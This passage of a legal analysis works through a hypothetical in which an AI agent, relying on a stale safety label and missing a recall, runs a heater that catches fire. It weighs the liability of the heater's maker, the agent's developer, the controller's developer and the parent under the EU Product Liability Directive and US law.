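Three weeks later, a parent asks an agent from another company to heat a bedroom for five hours. The agent can search the web but relies on the label "Max-6h-cont", which its controller saved when the parent set up the heater. The connector catches fire in the fifth hour, and the fire injures a child and damages a neighbour's furniture.

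| Party | What the Directive's text provides | What a court would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Heater's maker | Liability without fault for a defective heater, even if somebody else's mistake contributed | Whether a five-hour run was still foreseeable after the recall |
| Agent's developer | Liability as a manufacturer if the software was defective and the developer supplied it commercially | Whether an agent that doesn't look for recalls is defective |
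| Controller's developer | The same | Whether a controller that never refreshes safety labels is defective |
| Parent | Possibly less compensation for the parent's own losses, if the parent was at fault | Whether relying on the agent was careless |

The claim against the heater's maker is the strongest. The court must consider the recall as evidence, but the recall doesn't create a presumption of a defect. A fire during ordinary use may create that presumption by itself, because it is an obvious malfunction. The maker couldn't argue that the defect arose after the sale, and would struggle to argue that it was undiscoverable, because the maker discovered it before the fire. The maker's best argument is that nobody should have run the heater for five hours after the recall, but this seems weak because makers know that many owners never act on a recall notice.

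The maker also couldn't reduce the claim by showing that the agent should have read the notice. Under the Directive, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the liability of a maker whose defective product contributed to the damage.

The liability of the agent's developer is less certain. Under the preamble, software is a product even if the user reaches it through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Whether the agent was defective depends on the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account the foreseeable effects of the products it works with. If the developer advertised the agent as able to run a home safely, a court could reasonably expect it to check for recalls of a heater. That expectation is weaker for a general assistant that found the heater through a hobbyist's add-on. It would also matter whether the notice identified the heater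 clearly enough for the agent to match it. Nicolas expects that only the first court decisions will show when software errors justify compensation.

The outcome could depend on the evidence. Once the family has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose the agent's records, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the family need only show that one was likely, without explaining how the AI model works. A log showing that the agent found the notice and dismissed it would hurt the developer's case more than a log showing that the agent's search failed because the database was offline.

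If both products were defective, the child could claim full compensation from either company, and the company that paid could then try to recover a share from the other. The Directive wouldn't cover the agent if volunteers had developed and supplied it free of charge as open-source software outside any business.

Asking the parent first would change liability less than one would expect from Jang-woo's table. If the agent had found the notice and asked whether to exceed four hours, and the parent had said yes, the parent's fault could reduce or rule out the parent's own compensation under the Directive. But fault counts against injured people only if it is their own or that of someone they are responsible for. Neither a neighbour nor a child is responsible for the parent, so judging by the text, both could still recover in full from the companies.

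If the heater had reached the market in 2025, the maker would come under the 1985 rules, but an agent first released in 2027 would come under the new ones. The family could still sue the maker over a connector that was weak from the start. The maker would have a defence if it could not have discovered the fault with the knowledge available in 2025, even if it learned of the fault later.

In an American court, the family could claim that the heater was defective when sold and, in many states, that the maker didn't do enough to warn them afterwards. On the second claim, a jury might find one email to an unused address inadequate if the maker could have sent an alert through the heater's app. The maker could answer that the agent had access to the notice. With drugs, courts do accept a warning to an intermediary, since the maker normally has to warn the doctor instead of the patient. But a doctor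 is a trained professional with a duty to the patient, and there is no settled rule that a warning available to software counts as a warning to the software's user.

The family could sue the agent's developer for negligence, but they would have to prove that a reasonably careful developer would have made the agent check for recalls. Strict product liability is less certain because American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. State law would determine how much the parent's own carelessness reduced the parent's compensation.
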